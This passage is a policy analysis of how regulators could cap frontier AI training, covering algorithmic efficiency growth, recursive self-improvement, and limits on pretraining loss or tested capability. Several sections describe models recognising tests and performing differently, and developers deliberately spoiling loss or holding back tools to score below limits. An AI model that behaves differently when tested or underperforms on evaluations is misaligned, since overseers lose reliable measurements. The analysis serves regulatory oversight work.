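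People elsewhere report much smaller effects. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported that AI multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. They also reported working three times as fast, but METR expects speed to overstate value, since people may use the extra time on less important tasks. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of these numbers, but they point in the same direction as Anthropic's polls.

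Counts of finished work avoid some problems with self-reports. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the code was as useful per line as before and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

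A randomised trial would be more convincing, but such trials are becoming difficult to run. METR (2026) tried to compare how quickly developers completed tasks with and without AI, and found that more of them now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. This probably made the measured benefit too small, because the people who gained most from AI stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. An inspector trying to separate AI's contribution from everything else would also struggle to find researchers who still work without it.

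OpenAI gives a different account of its own progress. Its models' pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, and the company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Both accounts could be correct. OpenAI was explaining a change in pretraining loss, while METR was explaining a change in benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. AI may help more with post-training, where researchers can often check an improvement quickly. Neither measure separates better methods from more compute. But OpenAI's account shows that a regulator who saw a sudden improvement in 2026 couldn't have assumed that AI had caused it, or that it would speed up further progress.

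OpenAI nevertheless thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. It argues from mathematics, where its models went from modest results to solving one open problem after another after a single upgrade. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which should slow such a change, but its researchers have also overlooked simple ideas for years. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. If either forecast is right, a regulator indexing a cap would face something closer to the doubling in the example.

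### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better methods produce more capable AI, which can help researchers find still better methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this feedback would keep accelerating progress even if the number of researchers, the amount of compute and other outside inputs stayed the same. Their main condition can be written as

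r × p × s > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI systems. The variable p is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and s is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Suppose better methods make training 10% more efficient. With s at 6.5, the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the next model scores about 0.6 points higher. That raises research effort, which leads to a further gain in efficiency. If this gain is more than 10%, each round is larger than the last and progress accelerates. If it is less, the effect shrinks with every round.

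Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3× a year. The acceleration would then sustain itself if p were above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To compare this threshold with experience, Cunningham and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made software engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI raised their productivity by a factor of 4. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, research became about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of 4 is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower. They conclude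 that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

This conclusion depends on the same efficiency estimate that an indexed cap requires. If efficiency has grown 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, instead of 3×, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold for p falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. The feedback would then already be strong enough to sustain itself. But research effort may also have grown faster than 3× a year, which would lower r again. Regulators therefore need a better estimate of current efficiency growth before they can say with much confidence whether it will accelerate.

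The newer reports from Anthropic's staff don't settle the question either. At the threshold of 15% per point, research productivity doubles after about five points. If Anthropic's models were gaining 28 points a year, twice the recent trend on Epoch AI's index, five points would take about two months. A doubling over "a few months" could therefore be just above or well below the threshold, even before allowing for exaggeration in the polls.

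Regulators might get an earlier warning from companies' spending. In another of the paper's formulas, p equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. That number is the value of improving the AI relative to running more copies of it. For p to reach 0.15, running AI systems would have to take up at least half of the research budget. No public data show the current share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. An inspector could read this kind of figure from a company's accounts much sooner than they could detect a new trend in efficiency.

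### Acceleration that stops

AI could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues expect this if AI improves some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two necessary steps each take half of a training run's compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. After a tenfold improvement in that step, the run needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original compute, so overall efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.8. Another tenfold improvement in the same step reduces the compute needed to 0.505 of the original, which brings the total gain to just under a factor of 2.

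A regulator who saw the 1.8× gain and set the cap to allow for a second gain of the same size would make it about 1.7 times too tight, because the second improvement adds only 9%. This error is the opposite of the one in the first example, but the early measurements could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, regulators would have to know which parts of training the AI systems had improved and how much more each part could improve.

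AI may also speed up progress mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress on all tasks. An efficiency index based on coding tests would then rise faster than one based on broader abilities, and regulators would have to decide which abilities the cap is meant to limit. If they mainly feared AI that can break into computer systems, the coding index would be the right one.

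### How much compute does research need?

A compute cap could slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it, because researchers need compute to develop and test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much they need. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in its inventors' published experiments and, where he could, recorded the speed of their hardware.

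The compute used in the experiments behind each innovation varies enormously. The transformer's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Those for multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much. Nine innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware, such as one way of dividing a training run among chips, which took the equivalent of about 480 H100s to test.

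Barnett finds that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have prevented only about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100s. The next table uses his list to count how many would have been possible under various limits on total operations. The last column leaves out 13 innovations that he classes as mathematically equivalent to older methods, because they mainly make training faster or save memory and do little to reduce the number of operations a developer needs.

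| Limit on total operations, in FLOP | Possible innovations, out of 36 | Possible without the equivalent methods, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 7 |
| 10²² | 24 | 12 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 16 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | 23 |

A limit of 10²¹ FLOP on the total compute for an innovation's experiments would have allowed half of all the innovations but fewer than a third of those that matter most to an indexed cap. Strict limits would therefore have slowed the relevant kind of progress more than the paper's headline result suggests. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, would have prevented none of the listed innovations. An indexed cap restricts researchers less than such a limit, because it applies to each training run separately and allows any number of smaller experiments.

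Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the progress up to 2023 to two innovations, the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. The transformer would have been possible under every limit in the table, but the experiments behind the 2022 correction took about 10²³ FLOP, so only the loosest limit would have allowed them as published.

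These totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than they show. The list also excludes post-training methods and anything that closed laboratories kept secret. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner, or spread the work over several budget periods.

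Compute limits may have more effect in future. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number required grew by 2.5× a year (95% interval: 1.9× to 3.4×). Computing performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips alone can't explain the increase. If the trend continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A limit at that level would then affect about half of these innovations, although researchers might manage with less.

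### Why past rates may not hold under a cap

Estimates of past efficiency growth come from years in which developers quickly increased both their largest training runs and their research budgets. A binding cap would stop the growth in the largest runs, and would remove the part of the gain that appears only as runs get bigger. The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives an extreme example:

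capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. With T held at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. If real algorithms worked like this, a fixed cap would eventually stop progress without any indexing. They probably don't, but some of the gains measured in the past would shrink or disappear.

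A cap could also slow growth in research effort. If developers earned less because they couldn't sell stronger models, they might hire fewer researchers and buy fewer chips. With a return to research of 1, efficiency would eventually grow only as fast as research effort. If effort grew 1.5× a year instead of 3×, regulators who kept dividing the cap by 3 each year would make it twice as tight as intended after the first year.

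Other effects work in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs. If a cap stopped those runs and OpenAI moved that compute to experiments, it would have about 11% more for experiments. Existing AI systems could also keep doing research, because a cap on training doesn't limit their use.

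The direction of research might also change. Barnett thinks a strong cap could encourage researchers to look for methods that suit smaller training runs. Cunningham and colleagues likewise suggest that many past innovations may favour large runs because developers were planning large runs. Methods designed for runs just below the cap would weaken it most directly, and past data contain little evidence of how quickly researchers could find them.

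An indexed cap that worked perfectly would also weaken the feedback between AI and research. It would hold effective compute constant, so pretraining would stop making new models better at research, even as methods improved. Developers could still get more out of the models by running more copies or improving their post-training. But if the cap were too loose, pretraining would again produce models that were better at research. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, slack of 3.2 would allow a model about 7.5 points stronger. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, that model would make research about 1.9 times as productive. The next efficiency gain could then be larger than the regulators expected, which would make another error in the cap more likely.

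Past growth rates are useful for setting the cap's first reduction, but not much beyond it. A cap would probably slow efficiency growth at first, because developers would lose the gains that depend on ever larger training runs. Growth could later speed up again as AI systems do more of the research and developers shift towards smaller-scale methods. Regulators would have to measure the new rate under the cap, at the scale of the runs it permits.

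### Could AI speed up the measuring too?

More frequent measurements would greatly reduce slack. If the acceleration in the first example were smooth, revising the cap every three months instead of every six would lower slack at the end of the third half-year from 10 to 2.2. Monthly revisions would lower it to 1.1.

AI systems could take over much of the work of measuring algorithmic efficiency. They can rebuild old training methods, rerun comparisons, search code for changes and collect published results, as they did for METR's note on the pace of discoveries. METR's *Notes* also lists a November 2026 study in which agents explored 55 tests of AI systems. It found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their abilities from tests of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. A model that can recognise a test might perform differently on it, so inspectors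 would have to check more than the scores.

More AI labour wouldn't shorten the training runs. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed takes about a month to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and a comparison at that scale could need several attempts. AI also can't give inspectors data that a developer refuses to share. Governments might distrust an efficiency estimate produced with AI from the company under inspection, or from a company in a rival country.

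If AI doubled the pace of research and halved every delay in measurement, slack would stay the same. With efficiency growing 3× a year and a nine-month-old estimate, slack is 3^0.75, or about 2.3. With efficiency growing 9× a year and an estimate half as old, slack is 9^0.375, which is also about 2.3. But if six of the nine months are spent training and releasing models, and AI can halve only the remaining three, the estimate would be seven and a half months old and slack would rise to about 3.9.

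## Could a limit be set on pretraining loss or tested capability instead?

Regulators could avoid estimating algorithmic efficiency by limiting the result of training instead of the compute used. If they prohibited models with a pretraining loss below 0.70, a developer whose methods became three times as efficient would reach 0.70 with a third of the compute and then have to stop. Regulators would not need to adjust the limit or find out how the developer saved the compute.

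OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits of this kind in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive argued for limits on capability a few days later. Both ideas require measuring models instead of methods, so measurement can't begin until a model is at least partly trained.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposes that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements.

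Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss. To measure it, a tester runs the model through a text that was not in its training data and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30. Log-perplexity is their average, 0.83, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the fourth token, which the model thought unlikely. Perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

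OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this code because OpenAI relies on it most today. The table converts his figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI's models could do |
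|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Converse fluently |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason productively in written steps |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would then agree on the next limit. PYMNTS notes that he did not propose a value for the first limit or a date.

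If developers want a limit at 0.70, they may not have long to agree on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer pace, compared with almost three years at the earlier one.

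The reason for the change is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers it the leading explanation. Regulators running an indexed cap would need to settle the question, because they would have to distinguish better methods from extra compute, and a one-time catch-up from a lasting acceleration. They could leave it open under a loss limit, since a model with a loss of 0.70 is at the limit regardless of how the developer achieved it.

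### Comparing different laboratories

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, measured on OpenAI's internal code with OpenAI's permission. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable. With a common limit of 0.70, Microsoft would have about twice as far to go as a developer at 0.76, so the limit would stop the leader first and let the others catch up.

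MAI-2 Base illustrates how the two kinds of limit differ. Microsoft pretrained it for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that its pretraining is 4 to 12 times as FLOP-efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base's. To set an indexed cap, regulators would have to decide which number in that range to believe, whereas a loss limit would only require them to measure both models' loss on the same text.

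The log-perplexities that different developers report are not directly comparable, because they depend on the tokenizer. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of research notes, points out that changing the size of a model's vocabulary is enough to lower its perplexity. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,200-byte file into 300 tokens and another splits it into 400. A model that uses the first tokenizer and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token predicts the file as well as a model that uses the second and has 0.60, because both have a total loss of 240 (300 × 0.80 and 400 × 0.60).

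Dividing by bytes removes the difference:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models have a loss of 240 ÷ (1,200 × 0.693), or 0.29 bits per byte. The 0.20 difference in log-perplexity came entirely from the tokenizers and is almost as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's model at 0.76. Suleyman suggests using bits per byte when laboratories have different tokenizers. OpenAI might also need the conversion for its own curve, since it adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o.

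Bits per byte still depends on the text used for testing. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on scientific papers. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code if their training data included similar work by the same programmers. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

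Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading developers. That seems right for collecting the text, but the parties would still have to agree on how much weight to give code, biology or ordinary prose. A developer near the limit would prefer whichever mixture its model predicts worst.

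### Making a strong model score badly

Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get, so they have had little reason to inflate it, but a limit on how low loss can go would give them one. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it assigns that letter zero probability.

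A less extreme version would also work. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.68 gives a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens in a test. Each of those tokens adds −ln(0.000001), or 13.8, to the sum, which raises the average to about 0.81. The model would then appear no better than MAI-2 Base, although it would predict the other 99% as well as before.

Inspectors would probably notice this if they looked at the loss on each token as well as the average. Larsen and colleagues also want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to recover abilities the developer has hidden.

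Harder cases involve changes that a developer might make for good reasons. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting only the next one. Such a model might do badly on the agreed test even if nobody tried to cheat. Auditors would have to decide whether the change was legitimate and, if so, estimate the loss that an equally capable ordinary model would have had.

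Loss can rank models in the wrong order even when no developer has manipulated it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model can have very low perplexity on a sequence it does not predict correctly, and that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

For example, suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time. Its log-perplexity is 0.93. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 six times out of ten and 0.3 the other four times, when it gives a wrong token a higher probability. Its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.54, although it is right 60% of the time and the first model is right 90% of the time. A loss limit between these two values would stop the second model and allow the first. Differences this large are less likely between well-trained models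 when loss is averaged over long texts, but the limits under discussion are only a few hundredths apart.

### What a loss limit would leave out

Pretraining loss does not reflect what developers do after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness in his own proposal, noting that reasoning in written steps makes a model much more capable without lowering its pretraining loss.

A limit on pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5, released 29 months later. On METR's trend line, OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.05 over that time. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that 45-fold increase.

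Larsen and colleagues think the pretrained models of late 2026 may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That system could then build even more capable ones without breaking the loss limit. They are unsure how far post-training can go without better pretraining, but if they are right, a limit at 0.70 would come too late to prevent this.

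Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and says a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

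Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code either. This floor is above zero because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. In the scaling law used earlier, loss = L₀ + a/C^p, L₀ is the floor and C is effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured p at about 0.093 for small modern transformers. If that value applied here, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would take about 8 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.30. With a floor of 0.60, it would take about 1,700 times as much, because the remaining distance to the floor would halve. Regulators who relaxed the limit in equal steps could therefore allow a much larger gain in capability with each step. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

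A loss limit would not stop algorithmic progress either. Developers could keep finding better methods and save them for later, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If efficiency grew 3× a year during a two-year limit, a developer could use nine times as much effective compute with the same chips as soon as the limit ended. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the delay can still be worthwhile. They also want developers to limit research on pretraining methods.

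Overall, they think a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. They would impose a limit now, so they consider the unknown floor and the loose connection between loss and practical tasks less serious, since those problems mainly make it hard to decide when to impose one. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop near the current level for a few months, but it does not help regulators decide whether a loss of 0.72 is safe.

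### How early can inspectors check?

Inspectors can calculate a planned run's compute before it starts, but they can only predict its loss. Developers predict loss by training a series of small models in the same way, fitting a scaling law and extending the curve to the planned size. OpenAI has said that this predictability was a major aim of its GPT-4 project.

The prediction would have to be very accurate to be used for a limit. An error of 0.01 in loss equals about three weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, or more than five months at its earlier pace. The prediction also depends on the unknown loss floor, and on the developer training the large model in the same way as the small ones. To check it, inspectors would need the results of the small runs, from which they could learn nearly as much about the developer's methods as from an efficiency estimate.

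A developer might predict too high a loss to get approval, but a regulator would find out during the run, whereas it might never discover that an efficiency report was false. Inspectors could measure the loss on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and stop the run at the limit. Weekly measurements would give them five readings in a 38-day run like Microsoft's. Loss usually falls slowly late in a run, so they would have some warning. They would need a margin for the final phase, when developers typically make smaller adjustments to the parameters and loss falls faster.

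A loss limit is harder to enforce than a compute cap, though. A developer with too few chips cannot exceed a compute cap by much, but one training up to a loss limit already has the chips, the data and a nearly finished model, and can break the limit just by continuing to train. If inspectors discovered this a week later, the prohibited model would already exist.

### Limits on tested capability

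Capability tests would include the gains from post-training that a loss limit misses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed US legislation in an essay on 30 November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he wants developers to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous.

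In the article's Chinese version, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Amodei says the law could restrict the compute that companies use to improve AI, or prohibit training and deploying models above a certain level of capability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second and would let the responsible authority choose the level. He also proposes requiring developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. That rule needs no efficiency estimate, but someone still has to decide what counts as significantly stronger.

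Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, replied within hours by proposing capability tiers. Before entering the next tier, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, starting with whether people could see and understand what the model was doing. They promised to publish OpenAI's perplexity figures regularly. UA.News notes that they did not specify the government's role or any penalties. It adds that an agreement between competitors to slow down might count as collusion, so a limit set by law would be safer for them than a private one.

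Both plans depend on tests that may be too imprecise for a limit. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to tell how much more it could do. If regulators had set the limit at 24 hours, the central estimate would be half the limit and the upper end of the interval would be almost three times the limit. Regulators would have to decide in advance whether to use the upper end, which would prohibit some models that are below the limit, or the central estimate, which would allow some that are above it.

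Test scores may also exaggerate what models can do in practice, because tests consist mostly of well-defined tasks with easily checked answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google about real work inside the companies. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than forecast. If this is typical, a limit based on tests would stop some models that are less useful than their scores suggest. The exaggeration would be smaller for hacking, because breaking into a computer also has a clear result.

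Scores can also be too low. A developer that wants to stay below a limit could give its model poor instructions, few tools or little time to reason during testing. Pachocki expects models with lower loss to become better at recognising tests, which would make their results less trustworthy even if the developer was honest. And as benchmarks saturate, regulators would have to replace them and work out which score on the new test matches the old limit.

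The following table compares the three kinds of limit.

| Limit | Earliest check | Who could check | How a developer could distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed compute cap | Before training | Data-centre inspectors for compute; people with access to the developer's methods for efficiency | Report smaller efficiency gains, or hide part of a run |
| Pretraining loss | Prediction before training, measurement during it | A tester with the checkpoints and a secret text; auditors who can read the code and data | Change the tokenizer, data or training objective, or spoil some predictions |
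| Tested capability | On a checkpoint or a finished model, after enough post-training to show what it can do | Skilled evaluators with full use of the model | Hold back tools, instructions or computing time |

### Using compute to choose which models to test

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written before GPT-5 came out, defends a two-stage design similar to Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as a first filter. Developers would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would impose restrictions only on the basis of the results. For example, regulators could set the threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and the expected compute of GPT-5, then raise it if tests at the GPT-5 level found nothing dangerous.

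The alternative is to test every new model. According to Transformer, this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that obviously pose no risk, at a cost many start-ups could not afford. Other filters also have problems. For instance, regulators can only count a model's users after its release, which is too late to prevent some kinds of harm.

An efficiency estimate is still useful in this design, because better methods will eventually let developers train dangerous models using less compute than the threshold. Transformer does not address whether regulators should lower the threshold over time in response, but they would not need a precise estimate to do so. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train with current methods, and regulators test every model trained with more than 10²³. If efficiency grows 3× a year, developers could train such a model below the threshold in about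 four years. At 60× a year, they could do it in just over a year.

The design has a serious weakness as a replacement for a cap because the tests come after training. Transformer mainly addressed whether companies may deploy a model, and a test after training is early enough for that purpose.

Measuring loss during the run would fill part of this gap. Regulators could choose which runs to watch by how much compute they use, stop any run that reaches the loss limit, and test the finished models before anyone uses them. Measuring loss only requires running a checkpoint over a fixed text, which takes far less work than a full set of capability tests, so regulators could watch much smaller runs than they test. They would also need a separate rule for post-training, because a developer could make an existing model much more capable with too little compute to trigger monitoring or testing, and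 without changing its pretraining loss.

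## How could a cap be set without a precise estimate?

Governments that want a compute cap will have to set it without knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. They can still choose a sensible number by comparing the harm from a cap that is too loose with the harm from one that is too tight. They can also decide in advance what happens when evidence is missing and who can see the evidence that exists. Fisheries managers and US export officials have both had to administer limits that technology kept making outdated.

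### Which growth rate should regulators plan for?

Suppose regulators are setting next year's cap and a cap that is too loose does nine times as much harm as one that is too tight by the same factor. Let p be the probability that efficiency turns out no higher than the figure they plan for. If they raise that figure slightly, they avoid nine units of harm with probability 1 − p and cause one unit with probability p. They should keep raising it until the two balance:

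9 × (1 − p) = p

This gives p = 0.9, so they should plan for the 90th percentile, the growth rate they think has a one in ten chance of being too low.

The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. Treat that range as a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the growth factor follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then

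σ = ln(50 ÷ 1) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.19

and the 90th percentile is

6 × e^(1.28 × 1.19) ≈ 28

After a year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 3.6 × 10²³, a factor of 4.6 below the 1.7 × 10²⁴ that the median implies.

This calculation makes several assumptions. The range of 1× to 50× combines three separate 95% confidence intervals, and nobody has shown that it contains the true rate 90% of the time. The range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 7×, so the range doesn't quite fit a lognormal distribution with a median of 6×. The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the logarithm of the error.

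The ratio of nine is a value judgement. Barnett considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas regulators can raise a cap that proves too tight. A ratio well above one therefore seems right. But someone who expects the prohibited models to speed up medical research, and doubts that they are dangerous, could defend a ratio below one. Moderate disagreement about the ratio matters less. A ratio of 3 gives a planning figure of 13× a year, and a ratio of 19 gives 42×.

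Disagreement about the evidence matters more. The next table applies the same rule to four of the estimates described earlier. The published ranges for the last two are 80% intervals, so their upper ends are the 90th percentiles.

| Estimate | Central figure | 90th percentile | Cap after one year, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preferred formula | 2.8× | About 4× | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 28× | 3.6 × 10²³ |
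| Anson Ho's guess | 10× | 50× | 2 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20× | 200× | 5 × 10²² |

The central figures differ by a factor of 7 and the 90th percentiles by a factor of 50. Planning for a high percentile protects against surprises, but governments would then have to agree on how likely very fast progress is, the question on which they have the least evidence.

Regulators who have a rough idea of where danger begins could instead calculate the chance that a run at the cap reaches that level. Suppose danger begins at ten times the effective compute they want to allow, and they plan for the median of 6×. Under the lognormal assumption, the chance is about 3% after one year and about 17% after two years without a new measurement. A tenfold margin therefore gives much of the same protection as planning for a high percentile. Using both would reduce the chance after one year to below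 one in a thousand, but regulators would be tightening the cap twice to guard against the same uncertainty.

### What the caution would cost

If regulators plan for the 90th percentile and the distribution is right, there is a 90% chance that the cap will be lower than intended and a 50% chance that it will be lower by a factor of at least 4.6.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed needs about seven weeks to reach the median cap of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the stricter cap, it would have to stop after about a week and a half. Regulators would be refusing models that, with better information, they would probably consider harmless. Exemptions for narrow uses, like those in MIRI's draft, would reduce the number of harmless models refused but would not help a developer building a harmless general-purpose model.

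The gap between a cautious cap and one based on the median also widens the longer regulators go without measuring efficiency. After two years, the cautious cap would be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, 21 times tighter than the median implies, and developers and governments would have a good argument for abandoning it. A cautious cap therefore needs regular measurement just as much as one based on the median, because regulators can relax it safely only with new evidence.

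### Fishing days and better boats

Fisheries managers often limit the number of days each boat may fish. This limit loosens as equipment improves, just as a fixed compute cap loosens as algorithms improve. SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks* describes a 2019 paper by Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly, who examined more than 50 studies of boats' catching power. They found an average gain of 2% a year from equipment such as GPS, echo-sounders and acoustic cameras. At that rate, ten boats can catch as much after 35 years as twenty could at the start.

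To hold fishing pressure constant, a manager who allowed each boat 200 days a year would have to cut this to about 164 after ten years. According to UBC, where Palomares and Pauly work, managers who regulate fishing time usually ignore the creep. Pauly adds that most scientists who propose policies also ignore it, because their short studies count only nominal effort, such as the number of boats.

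The paper gives managers a way to estimate the creep and calculate a fleet's effective effort, the counterpart of effective compute. Managers can also limit the catch itself, as many fisheries do. A better boat then reaches its limit sooner but catches no more fish. Similarly, a developer with better methods would reach a loss limit sooner.

Ignoring the creep can also hide damage to fish stocks. In *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity* (2019), Pauly says that marine catches have fallen by 1.2 million tonnes a year since 1996 and that new technology helps the industry make up for scarcer fish. A manager who looked only at the catch per day could think a stock was healthy when better boats were keeping the catch up.

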